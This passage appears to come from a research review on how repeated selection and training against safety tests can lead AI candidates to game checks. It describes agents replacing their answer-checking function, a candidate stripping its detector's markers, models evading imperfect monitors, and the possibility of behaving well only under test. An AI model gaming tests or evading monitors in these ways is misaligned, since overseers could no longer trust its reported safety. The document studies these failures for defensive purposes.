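The audit by Oved and colleagues found some checks that worked. On the task of serving language models, 22 of 120 searches favoured a program that answered 2% of requests. A minimum on the share of requests answered kept these programs out of the results. Without it, such a program would have been the overall winner under all three search methods. The auditors found no exploits in the two geometry tasks, where the evaluators checked the output directly. These checks verified a plain fact about the finished product, which is harder to do for a property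 like honesty or harmlessness.

*AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for valid inputs on which an evolved program does worse than the human-written program it started from. The tool found 49 hidden weaknesses in 30 evolved programs for managing computer systems. In 25 cases the evolved program ran much more slowly, and others involved crashes, heavy memory use or worse solutions. One evolved program had grown from 45 lines to 456 and scored better on the benchmark, but it slowed down badly as the number of processors increased.

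Warning the language model about such weaknesses in its prompt didn't prevent them. When Zhou and colleagues put the tool inside the search and penalised every candidate that showed a weakness, the winning programs no longer showed them. Their benchmark gains also shrank, in some cases leaving them barely better than the human-written program, so part of the original gain had depended on the weaknesses. But the same tool guided selection and judged the result, so the winners may still have had weaknesses of a kind it tends to miss. AIDE² is still the stronger evidence that selection can reduce gaming, because hacking there fell on a test that played no part in the search.

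A check can also do harm by being too strict, even if no candidate games it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent looks for ways to cheat on a benchmark for coding agents and another patches the benchmark. In one experiment, a patch disabled a standard part of the Python language that honest solutions needed. Over six rounds, the share of honest attempts that passed fell to between 0% and 22%, depending on the round and the model. Relaxing the patches raised it to between 92% and 98%, and attacks held back for testing succeeded no more often than before, so the extra strictness had added no measurable protection. In an evolutionary search, a check like that would discard most of the honest candidates in every round, and the next generation would descend from whichever candidates had found a way around it.

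## What passing a safety test shows after repeated selection

How much evidence of safety a pass provides depends on how the developer found the candidate that passed. A test can provide good evidence when a developer uses it once, on finished models, but almost none after the developer has used it to select candidates for 50 rounds.

### Testing at the end or during training

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on training language models against monitors of their written reasoning, cites an argument that validating against a misalignment detector is very different from training against one. In the argument's example, a developer has a list of ideas for training a model, and only 10% of them produce an aligned model, roughly one that pursues what its developers intend. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

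Suppose the developer saves the test for the end. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it, and if it fails, throws it away and tries again. Of every 100 models, about nine will be aligned and pass, and another nine will be misaligned and pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. This is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models).

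Here the odds start at 10 to 90. The pass rates of 90% and 10% multiply them by nine, which makes them even. On average, the developer needs between five and six training runs to get one pass.

The developer could instead penalise failure during training. The argument assumes that the test is easy to evade, meaning that for every misaligned model that fails, there is another with almost the same weights that is also misaligned but passes. Training can then satisfy the test with a small change that leaves the model misaligned. Every model would pass, but the chance that one is aligned may still be 10%. The 10% is a guess about how training would proceed, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions.

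Saving the test for the end helps much less if few ideas work and the test is weak. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. Passing three independent tests of that quality would raise it to 7.5%.

The ideas may also succeed or fail together, since the same people think of them and rely on the same understanding of how models learn. In the extreme case, either all the ideas work (a 10% chance) or none do (90%). A model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work, so the chance that a passing model is aligned depends on how many models failed before it. It is only 10% after one failure and about 1% after two. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes will end up with an aligned one 10% of the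 time, the same as with no test.

According to one reply, Bayes' rule still applies, but training against a test can change both the pass rates and the starting odds. If training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and made the test useless, the chance of alignment would be 60%, which is better than 50%. Such a gain is most plausible early in training, when a weak model can't yet evade the test and its values are still forming. Training against imperfect measures of good behaviour can also help to produce it, according to the essay on monitors. But a penalty for admitting mistakes could favour a model that hides them over a mostly honest one with small faults. So the developer has to ask whether, at a given stage of training, a model can satisfy the test more easily by becoming safer or by evading it.

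### One round and many

Evolution lies between the two cases. Its first round resembles retraining until something passes. If the developer made all the candidates before testing any, the test did not influence what they are like, and Bayes' rule applies to those that pass.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) sets out how far a single selection can shift a model's outputs. In best-of-n selection, a model produces n outputs and a scorer picks one. The method can return only what the model could already produce. It can shift the distribution of outputs by at most log n − (n − 1)/n in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This limit is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. If one output in 1,000 has a fault, the best of ten will have it at most 1% of the time, however highly the scorer rates it.

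Even a single selection without training can do harm. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), choosing the top-scoring response can worsen reward hacking when the scorer is flawed.

In evolutionary training, each round starts from the survivors of the previous one, so the effects of selection multiply. A rule that keeps the top fifth of a population can make a trait at most five times as common in one round. Over five rounds, if offspring inherit the trait faithfully, it can become up to 3,125 times as common. A fault that began in one candidate out of 3,125 could then be in every candidate.

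Wahi gives an example from a production system that looks for defects and explains its findings to a judge model. A mutation of the system's prompt raised the judge's pass rate for the explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Because the mutation is in the prompt, it applies to every later input, unlike a lucky phrase in a single answer.

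With random mutation, a change that gets a candidate past the test has to appear by chance before selection can copy it. A language model that writes the mutations and is given the test results can use them to produce such changes, which makes the process more like training against the test.

It is uncertain how much more gaming repeated selection causes in practice. Liu and colleagues searched for loopholes in simulated regulations using both an evolutionary search and best-of-n, which made the same number of attempts in one batch without feedback. Best-of-n found 54% of the known loopholes, about the same as the evolutionary search. But this comparison measures how many loopholes a search can find, not how common a loophole becomes once candidates that use it have offspring.

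### Candidates that pass by luck

Two calculations illustrate how a pass can mislead. The figures in both are invented.

Suppose a safety test has 200 independent cases and the limit is 2%, so a candidate passes with at most four violations. A candidate with a true violation rate of 4%, twice the limit, passes 9.5% of the time. If the population contains ten such candidates and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

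1 − (1 − 0.095)¹⁰ = 63%.

If one safe candidate with a true rate of 1% is added, it will pass 95% of the time. On average, about one unsafe candidate and one safe candidate will pass. A candidate that passes therefore has an even chance of being safe, for the same reason as in the retraining argument, because the safe candidate is ten times as likely to pass but the unsafe ones outnumber it ten to one. If the unsafe candidates also score higher on the task, a rule that ranks passing candidates by task score will choose an unsafe one 63% of the time.

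More rounds give unsafe candidates more chances to pass. If each of five rounds produces ten new unsafe candidates with a true rate of 4%, the chance that at least one passes is 99%. But if the developer retests every passing candidate on 200 new cases, an unsafe candidate passes both tests 0.9% of the time, and a safe one 90% of the time. An unsafe candidate would pass a single test with 1,000 cases about 0.03% of the time.

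The calculation assumes that the candidates' results are independent, but related candidates tend to fail on the same cases. Ten near-copies of one agent are less likely than ten unrelated agents to include one that passes by luck, but if one of them does, many of the others probably will too. Eight passes in such a population are therefore much weaker evidence than eight independent passes.

### Faults that descendants inherit

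Adding more test cases of the same kind doesn't help detect a fault that never shows up in them. Suppose that 10% of a large population is safe, 89.9% is unsafe in a way the test detects, and 0.1% is unsafe in a way it misses. The test works perfectly on the first two groups. After the developer removes every candidate that fails, the undetected group makes up 0.1/10.1, or about 1%, of those left. At this point the test has worked very well, since a candidate that passes has about a 99% chance of being safe.

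Suppose the undetected fault also helps with the task, so that candidates with the fault leave 1.2 times as many copies per generation as safe ones. The ratio of faulty to safe candidates then grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation.

| Generations after the first cull | Candidates that pass | Unsafe share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 10 | 100% | 6% |
| 20 | 100% | 28% |
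| 26 | 100% | 53% |
| 40 | 100% | 94% |

The unsafe candidates become a majority in generation 26, but the test results don't show the change because the pass rate is 100% throughout. The test removed the competitors of these initially rare candidates, and the task score then favoured them, without any candidate learning to evade the test.

The result depends heavily on the assumed advantage. If the fault doubles the number of copies, unsafe candidates become a majority in 7 generations. If it adds only 5%, they take 95 generations. If the fault doesn't affect the task score, their expected share stays at 1%, and if it lowers the score, they gradually disappear. It is therefore useful for developers to ask whether a fault the test might miss would make the task easier.

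The calculation also assumes a very large population and exact copying. A population of 32 has only about a 3% chance of starting with any candidate that has the undetected fault. A single such candidate could also die out by chance before it spread. If its number of copies varies at random around an average of 1.2, its line survives only about 31% of the time. Mutation increases the risk by continually introducing new faults. If one in 1,000 offspring of safe candidates acquires the undetected fault, a large population that starts without it will have an unsafe majority after about 29 generations.

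### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail under optimization pressure, and these call for different remedies.

The regressional form is statistical. Selection favours lucky errors, as with the ten unsafe candidates that sometimes pass. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect cannot be avoided. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an account of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the easiest form to beat, using Bayes' rule. These claims are compatible because the developer can't stop lucky candidates from passing, but can estimate how many will and give a pass less weight accordingly.

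The extremal form appears when selection moves candidates into a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal. This can happen because the developer fitted the measure to ordinary cases, or because different rules apply at the extremes. In the inheritance calculation, for example, the test was almost perfect for the original population, but by generation 26 most candidates are of a type that made up only one in 1,000 of it. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. Bayes' rule doesn't help much if the developer still uses the pass rates from the first population.

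In the causal form, someone's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking, which raises scores and makes them a poorer guide to what pupils know. Similarly, a developer might add examples in the format of the safety test to every candidate's prompt. Altering the measure directly, as when a teacher changes the grades, also counts as the causal form. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers its detector relied on did this, though in that case a candidate made the change, not the developer.

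The adversarial form of Goodhart's law requires another agent with its own goals that acts on its knowledge of the measure. Selection alone made Ofria's digital organisms stop replicating under test. The organisms had no goals, although their behaviour looked adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution in a footnote as a kind of selection pressure, and selection pressure alone can produce the regressional and extremal forms. A capable language model could add the adversarial form by recognising tests and behaving well only during them. It could then pass in the first round, before selection had any effect.

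*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a measure too hard is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the difference depends on how common very large errors are, meaning the tails of the gap between measure and goal. If such errors are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and stricter selection makes the true result worse. A developer will seldom know which version applies, because large errors are rare in the tests used to check the measure.

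### A pass that lost its meaning

Reinforcement learning lets researchers measure directly how the value of a pass changes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) to train language models against an imperfect automatic checker. In GRPO, a model gives several answers to each prompt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each run used only 320 answers, in 20 rounds.

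| Average over five runs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the checker accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Answers that were correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 56.2% | 97.8% |

An answer that the checker accepted had about a 44% chance of being correct before training and about a 2% chance afterwards, although the checker was the same. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five runs, and again when the experimenters started from a model trained on a different mixture of examples.

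This result is worse than the pessimistic case in the retraining argument, in which training against the test leaves the share of good models unchanged. Here training nearly eliminated the correct answers. But wrong answers that fooled the checker were more common than correct ones at the start, so training only had to reinforce them. Evolution would be slower where a fault is rare, as in the inheritance calculation, but could be just as fast if most of the first population had the fault.

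### Evolution strategies and reward hacking

Some experiments suggest that evolution is less prone to gaming than reinforcement learning. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used an evolution strategy to adjust all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the method scored 30 copies of the model, each with random noise added to its weights, then moved the model's weights towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly.

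To study side effects, researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for the length of its answers. The reward was highest when an answer was as long as the shortest correct one, regardless of its content. For example, if the shortest correct answer to a question about primary colours were "Red", any three characters would earn the full reward.

GRPO sometimes found this loophole and produced short strings of nonsense symbols when training included no penalty, or only a weak one, for departing from the original model. A stronger penalty prevented this. The evolution strategy had no such penalty and never produced nonsense in the reported runs, four at each setting. Weak optimisation doesn't explain the difference, since the evolution strategy's average rewards of 0.889 and 0.919 were higher than the 0.867 and 0.871 that GRPO earned at the settings where it produced nonsense.

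Qiu and colleagues suggest that an evolution strategy is harder to game because it improves the average score of many models with slightly different weights. A trick that stops working when the weights change slightly will score badly on average. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence. Averaging also wouldn't protect against a trick that survives small weight changes, such as always giving a one-word answer.

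The result applies only partly to other evolutionary methods. PBT and the program searches copy individual winners, so one candidate with a fragile trick can have many offspring before further changes break the trick.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, later compared the same two methods on two smaller models and four reasoning tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, which contradicts the large advantage for evolution that Qiu and colleagues had reported. Abdi and colleagues also tracked one model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning not used in training. The score stayed stable under GRPO but fell by about 10% from its best level under the evolution strategy, and it kept falling after the model had stopped improving at the new task.

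Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that the evolution strategy matched or beat GRPO on four tasks if it ran for long enough. But when they trained a model on the four tasks in turn, the evolution strategy moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under the evolution strategy but rose to 78.3% under GRPO. Its ability to follow instructions improved by 2.2 points under the evolution strategy and declined by 1.3 under GRPO.

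Their explanation is that moving the weights in most directions has little effect on the score. The evolution strategy gets no useful information about those directions, so the weights drift at random along them. The squared distance they drift should therefore grow with the number of weights and steps, and shrink as the population gets larger. The measured changes closely matched this prediction.

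Neither follow-up measured reward hacking or safety. But if a safeguard depends on weights that the score gives no information about, the same random movement could gradually weaken it, as drift does in a population. An evolution strategy may then be less likely to exploit a flaw in the score and more likely to change behaviour that the score doesn't measure. In that case, a safety result from round 100 would be weak evidence about the model at round 300, even if its task score had barely changed.

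### Penalising or discarding what the test catches

Another reinforcement-learning experiment compared two ways of using an imperfect detector while training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with GRPO on programming problems. A flaw let the model replace the function that checked its answers. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of answers. After 80 to 100 training steps without any countermeasure, it did so regularly, and in the final test it cheated on 79% of problems.

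The researchers then added monitors that flagged cheating, and tested two methods of handling flagged answers. The first deducted as many points as a correct answer would earn. The second excluded the answers from training. They ran each combination of monitor and method three times.

Penalising prevented cheating better than discarding did. With a perfect monitor, penalised models almost never cheated, while models trained with discarding cheated 0.9% of the time. The remaining cheating occurred because the monitor didn't count answers that solved the problem correctly but also replaced the checking function, so training continued to reward replacing the function. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs with discarding and one with penalties. Discarding did less damage to the model's programming performance, which was 2.3 percentage points higher than with penalties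 at equal monitor accuracy.

The single failure with penalties shows how to set a penalty weight when a detector misses some violations. An answer that seemed correct earned 3.5 points, including 0.5 for its format. The penalty was 3 points, and the monitor caught 90% of cheating, so cheating earned on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points.

An honest wrong answer earned 0.5, so cheating was still the higher-scoring strategy on problems the model couldn't solve. To remove that advantage, the penalty would have had to exceed 3/0.9, or about 3.3 points.

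Discarding failed in a different way. In one run, the monitor was a language model that was less accurate on long answers. The trained model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the monitor came to flag nearly all of them. The few answers still used for training were almost all undetected cheating, so training strongly reinforced cheating. In runs where cheating took over, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. The researchers suspected that the models were learning to evade the monitors, but had too few such runs to be sure.

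Accuracy alone didn't determine how much cheating remained. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, was right only 80% of the time during training, yet penalties based on it eliminated cheating. Penalties from an artificially weakened monitor with 90% accuracy left an average cheating rate of 15%. The probe may have detected early signs of cheating as well as cheating itself, though the researchers didn't establish this.

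The comparison matters for evolution because selection mostly works like discarding. Under GRPO, a penalty pushes the model away from the flagged behaviour. In a ranked population, a failing candidate at worst leaves no offspring, whether a filter removes it or a penalty ranks it last, and its failure doesn't push the survivors away from what it did. There are two exceptions: evolution strategies, which move away from random changes that score poorly, and program searches in which the language model reads why earlier candidates failed. In other searches, the developer has to rely more on the test catching related faults, such as replacing the checking function in an otherwise correct answer.

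### Choosing among finished versions

The developer can also train without the safety test and use it afterwards to choose among saved versions of the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tried this for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In most cases, choosing an earlier version avoided the problem completely and kept more than 90% of the task performance.

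This worked because the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, which left a version that could do the task and was still aligned. When the training data taught reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared early and was inseparable from learning the task.

Even when the method worked, one test was not enough. Training also made some models less truthful, and only 5 of the 15 affected cases showed both this decline and emergent misalignment. A developer who chose a version using only one of these measures could easily have picked a version that failed the other.

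## Keeping the safety test independent of the search

Developers usually address gaming and lucky passes by keeping some of the evidence free from the search's influence. This takes test cases and computing time, and the developer may have to reject safe candidates because it can't prove they are safe.

### Feedback, selection and the final test

A search can use safety results as feedback for the candidates or the language model that rewrites them, to select which candidates to copy, and to evaluate the final candidate. Each use needs its own test cases, because a result is not independent evidence about a candidate that it helped to produce. In AIDE², for example, the research agents saw public scores, selection used private scores, and Srikanth and colleagues made the final comparison on outside benchmarks.

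A test can be hidden without being held out. It is hidden if the candidates can't see its cases or its checking code, and held out if its results don't affect any choice during the search. The private scores in AIDE² were hidden but not held out. Hiding a test helps, but selection can still favor candidates that get around it, as happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine with a checker it couldn't read.

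A developer can use a final test only once, because if the candidate fails and the developer resumes the search, the result has become part of selection. A developer who expects to make several attempts needs several final tests or a safe way to reuse one.

### How a hidden test leaks

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to show the danger of reusing a holdout set. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half the points for training and the other half as the holdout. Their procedure kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was large enough in each. It then built a classifier from the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations.

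The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on both the training data and the holdout, but no better than chance on new data. Each check of the holdout revealed only whether an accidental correlation in one half also appeared in the other, but over 10,000 attributes this was enough to overfit the holdout. An evolutionary search can overfit a hidden test in the same way by using it to accept or reject thousands of small changes, even if nobody looks at the test cases.

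As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which reveals as little as possible about the hidden data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, would work on a safety test like this:

1. The algorithm calculates the candidate's violation rate on visible cases and on hidden cases.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, it returns the visible rate. The search learns only that the rates roughly agree.
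3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden rate with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The holdout can be used to answer a number of questions exponential in its size, as long as few of them reveal a discrepancy. On the random data, Thresholdout prevented the false result. When 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the procedure still found a good classifier. These experiments used less strict settings than the proof requires.

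Dwork and colleagues tested the method on classifiers with a threshold of 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A safety test would need much finer settings, because a threshold that large could miss a true violation rate of 5% when the visible rate is 1.5%. In their bound, the number of hidden cases grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so reducing that error from 4 points to half a point takes about 64 times as many cases.

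### Seldonian algorithms

A developer can also require proof before accepting a candidate. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), call algorithms that do this Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines the unsafe behaviour, the limit c and the acceptable probability of error δ. The algorithm then takes these steps:

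1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a single candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the coming test.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's unsafe behaviour.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the algorithm chose the candidate, so an evolutionary search can serve as step 2 as long as it never uses the second part of the data.

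Thomas and colleagues tested the method on insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it improved on the initial treatment using one to five months of data.

With δ at 5%, the procedure returns an unsafe candidate at most 5% of the time, but more than 5% of the candidates it returns can be unsafe. If the search produces only candidates with a true rate just above the limit, almost 5% of them will pass, and all of those will be unsafe.

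### Certifying candidate D

Candidate D had three violations in 200 cases, a measured rate of 1.5%. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the true rate at which three or fewer violations would occur only 5% of the time, which is about 3.8%. D is therefore not certified at a limit of 2%. E is not certified either, because its one violation gives an upper bound of about 2.4%. With 200 cases, only a candidate with no violations can pass. If D's measured rate stayed at 1.5%, D would need about 2,200 cases to pass.

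A candidate with no violations needs at least 149 test cases to pass, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%. If the developer tests ten finalists, the chance that an unsafe one passes is up to ten times as high. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the permitted error by ten, to 0.5%, so each finalist needs 263 cases without a violation. All ten can take the same 263 cases, as long as the developer chose the finalists beforehand.

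Tests this small reject many safe candidates. A candidate with a true violation rate of 1% gets through 149 cases without a violation 22% of the time, and through 263 cases 7% of the time. If a single candidate is tested on 1,000 cases, it can have up to 12 violations and still be certified. A candidate with a true rate of 1% would pass that test about 79% of the time.

Reusing the cases also makes the test less reliable. Dwork and colleagues show that the risk of a false pass grows at most in proportion to the number of different sequences of answers the search could have received. Suppose the search submits up to 20 candidates, one after another, to the same hidden cases, and learns only whether each passes. If it stops at the first pass, all earlier answers were failures, so only one sequence is possible before each attempt. A test with 297 cases and no violations permitted is then enough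 for all 20 attempts.

If the search instead uses 20 pass/fail answers of any kind before submitting a final candidate, there are about a million possible sequences of answers, and the test needs 835 cases. If the search learns the exact number of violations each time, the test needs about 9,200 cases. These are worst-case figures, but they show why a hidden test should return as little detail as possible.

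The method of calculating the bound matters too. A Student's t-test, which assumes averages follow a bell curve, would give D an upper bound of about 2.9% instead of 3.8%. It would give a candidate with no violations in 20 cases a bound of zero, because the results don't vary. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. Their earlier preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), explains that strictly valid versions tend to need too much data to be practical. But for rare violations, the exact calculation is easy and much safer.

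### What a confidence bound leaves out

A confidence bound on a measured rate accounts for the chance error ε but not the systematic error b. Suppose D has a violation rate of 1% on cases like those in the test and 10% in real use. A larger test with similar cases would only make the developer more confident in the 1% figure. Ofria's digital organisms, which stopped replicating under test, could have passed any number of test cases.

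Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the Seldonian method to language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each model to be helpful while keeping the average harm score of its answers below a limit. A second model, trained on human judgements of harm, produced the scores. During training they used a stricter limit than the real one, to make the model more likely to pass the final test on separate data.

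With δ at 10%, the method returned no unsafe models in 30 trials on the smallest model. This result barely confirms the guarantee, since 30 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5%, just under the 10% limit. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials include no example of the test rejecting one.

Chittepu and colleagues assume that prompts after release will resemble those in the test, but acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. The bound also applies to the cost model's scores, so a harmful answer that the model scores as harmless is counted as harmless in the certificate.

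The certificate also applies only to the candidate being tested. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate a model that someone else has already trained. Thomas and colleagues say their framework doesn't prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

### Changing the cases during the run

Using new test cases in every round prevents the search from adapting to particular questions. But one set may be harder than another, so results from different rounds are no longer comparable. The developer therefore has to retest the parents whenever it tests children on a new set, and it can't reuse an archived candidate's old score.

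A fresh sample from a fixed pool of test cases gives a valid estimate for that pool, even if some cases have appeared before, but it can't reveal behaviour that no case in the pool would trigger. A program that generates new cases has the same limitation if every case follows one template. The developer should also keep some old cases, because a safeguard may disappear once selection stops testing for it.

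*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends continual validation as the tasks and the evaluator drift, along with independent controls on what an agent may learn and do. This advice is sensible, but it is not an experimental result.

### Evaluators that evolve with the candidates

A fixed evaluator can become unreliable as candidates change. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes updating the evaluator alongside the model, including training it against the model's latest exploits. The survey also warns that the evaluator and model can settle on a new form of gaming that is harder to detect. Purely self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable evaluator, so some human judgement is still necessary.

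In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and Lane (2026) evolve coding agents together with a reviewer that grades their code. The system freezes each evaluator for a period called an epoch, then replaces it only if a challenger does better on held-out cases with known answers. Freezing keeps scores comparable within an epoch. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the system matched a version with a fixed evaluator at equal search cost and kept improving after that version stopped. This is good evidence that an evolving evaluator can guide a search, but the experiment measured coding performance, not safety.

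According to *VeriEvolve* (2026), systems of this kind still depend on something outside the loop, such as a benchmark, a formal verifier, known answers or human judgement. In one such system, agents evolve their own benchmark but can't change Lean, the program that checks their proofs. VeriEvolve builds evaluators without access to its benchmark's verifier, then uses that verifier to decide which evaluators to admit, to pick out false positives for further work, and to measure the results. Because the same verifier is used for selection and final measurement, information about it can leak into the evaluators. A developer who evolves safety evaluators would need two sets of known answers, one for promoting evaluators and one for the final test.

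### Several detectors

Using several detectors makes sense if they have different weaknesses. Suppose each of three detectors misses 20% of unsafe candidates. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of unsafe candidates will get past all three. But if none of them can detect one kind of unsafe candidate, which makes up 10% of the total, at least 10% will get through, and their descendants will keep getting through. False alarms also add up. If each detector independently rejects 5% of safe candidates, the three together will reject about 14%.

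Detectors that work in different ways, such as by reading code, observing behaviour or examining a model's internal activity, are more likely to miss different problems. Three language models with the same prompt may well miss the same ones. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) describes a system that builds evaluation metrics by combining failure detectors and checks them against fixed references.

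A developer can estimate what a detector misses by planting known faults. If the detector catches all of 59 planted faults, the developer can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 95% of faults like those. This test doesn't measure how well the detector catches other kinds of faults, including ones that selection may produce later.

Another option is to use two detectors for selection and save the third for the end. If candidates pass the first two more and more often but do no better on the third, they have probably learned to evade the first two. This weakens selection because the search can't remove problems that only the third detector detects. The argument is strong, but it still needs a direct test comparing one detector with several over many rounds of selection.

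### A statistical gate on each change

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system freezes the current version and the proposed one, compares them on fresh data, and adopts the new version only if there is strong enough evidence that it scores better.

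A long run contains many tests, so the permitted errors have to add up to a fixed total. For a total of δ, the kth test can use

αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)].

If δ is 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement is then at most 5%, however long the run lasts. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their share of δ, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

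An ordinary test becomes unreliable if the system checks the results as they arrive and stops as soon as they look good. One way to avoid this is to treat the test as a series of bets. The system starts with a stake of 1 and bets part of it on the new version in each comparison. If the new version is no better, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The system can therefore adopt the new version as soon as the stake reaches 20 and keep the error rate at or below 5%. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid.

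Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a program that calculates integrals. In each of 40 rounds, the system proposed a change to a setting and screened it with eight comparisons. They ran the process 2,000 times.

| Rule for adopting a change | Runs with a false adoption | Tasks solved at the end | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirmation with a 5% error each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
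| Gate with a 5% error for the whole run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject every change | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirmation on fresh data clearly helped, but the error budget for the whole run had no measurable benefit here. Under a stricter accuracy standard, screening alone made no mistakes, so the gate only added overhead. In four other simulations, the gate reduced the share of runs with a false adoption from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the false adoptions it prevented were of harmless changes with no effect, and runs with the gate ended with lower performance because it also rejected useful changes.

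They also tried the gate on an image classifier. The first change appeared to raise accuracy by 11.7 percentage points on development images and by 11.9 on 25,000 fresh draws, so the gate accepted it. The second gained 0.43 points on development images but lost 0.02 on fresh draws, so the gate rejected it. This shows that the procedure can work on a real network, though two decisions are too few to measure its error rate.

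None of these experiments certified safety. The gate certifies improvement on a chosen score but doesn't limit rare, catastrophic losses. It requires that the candidates cannot alter the evaluator, test data or error count.

A safety gate would usually have to show that a change had not made the system worse, which takes a lot of data. If the old and new versions both have a true violation rate of 2%, the developer needs about 9,700 test cases per version for an 80% chance of showing that the new one is less than half a percentage point worse.

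*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds similar gates into an agent that repairs software. The agent searches using tests it writes itself, and the official tests only measure the final result. In single runs with two strong language models, the system solved 28 of 52 problems instead of 24 with one model, and 34 instead of 29 with the other. But Sengupta left out the gate on changes to the agent's own code because it took too long, so the gains are not evidence that this gate works. Sengupta also calls it an "open conjecture" whether the published guarantees hold when an agent generates its own data.

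*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule that accepts a change only if it meets two conditions. The change must bring a large enough gain on tasks the agent used to fail, and it must not alter results by more than a set amount on tasks the agent used to complete. Suppose the agent fails 20% of its tasks, and its average score on the other 80%, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by at most 0.05. Losses on that 80% could lower the overall score by up to 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the gain on failed tasks must raise it by more than 0.04, plus a margin for measurement error.

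This rule could protect safeguards if the tasks included safety cases that the agent already handles well. But as the agent approaches a perfect score, the remaining gains become too small to outweigh the possible losses, and the rule blocks all further changes, even good ones. These are mathematical results, and Cai and colleagues did not test the rule on a safety measure.

### Checks along a lineage

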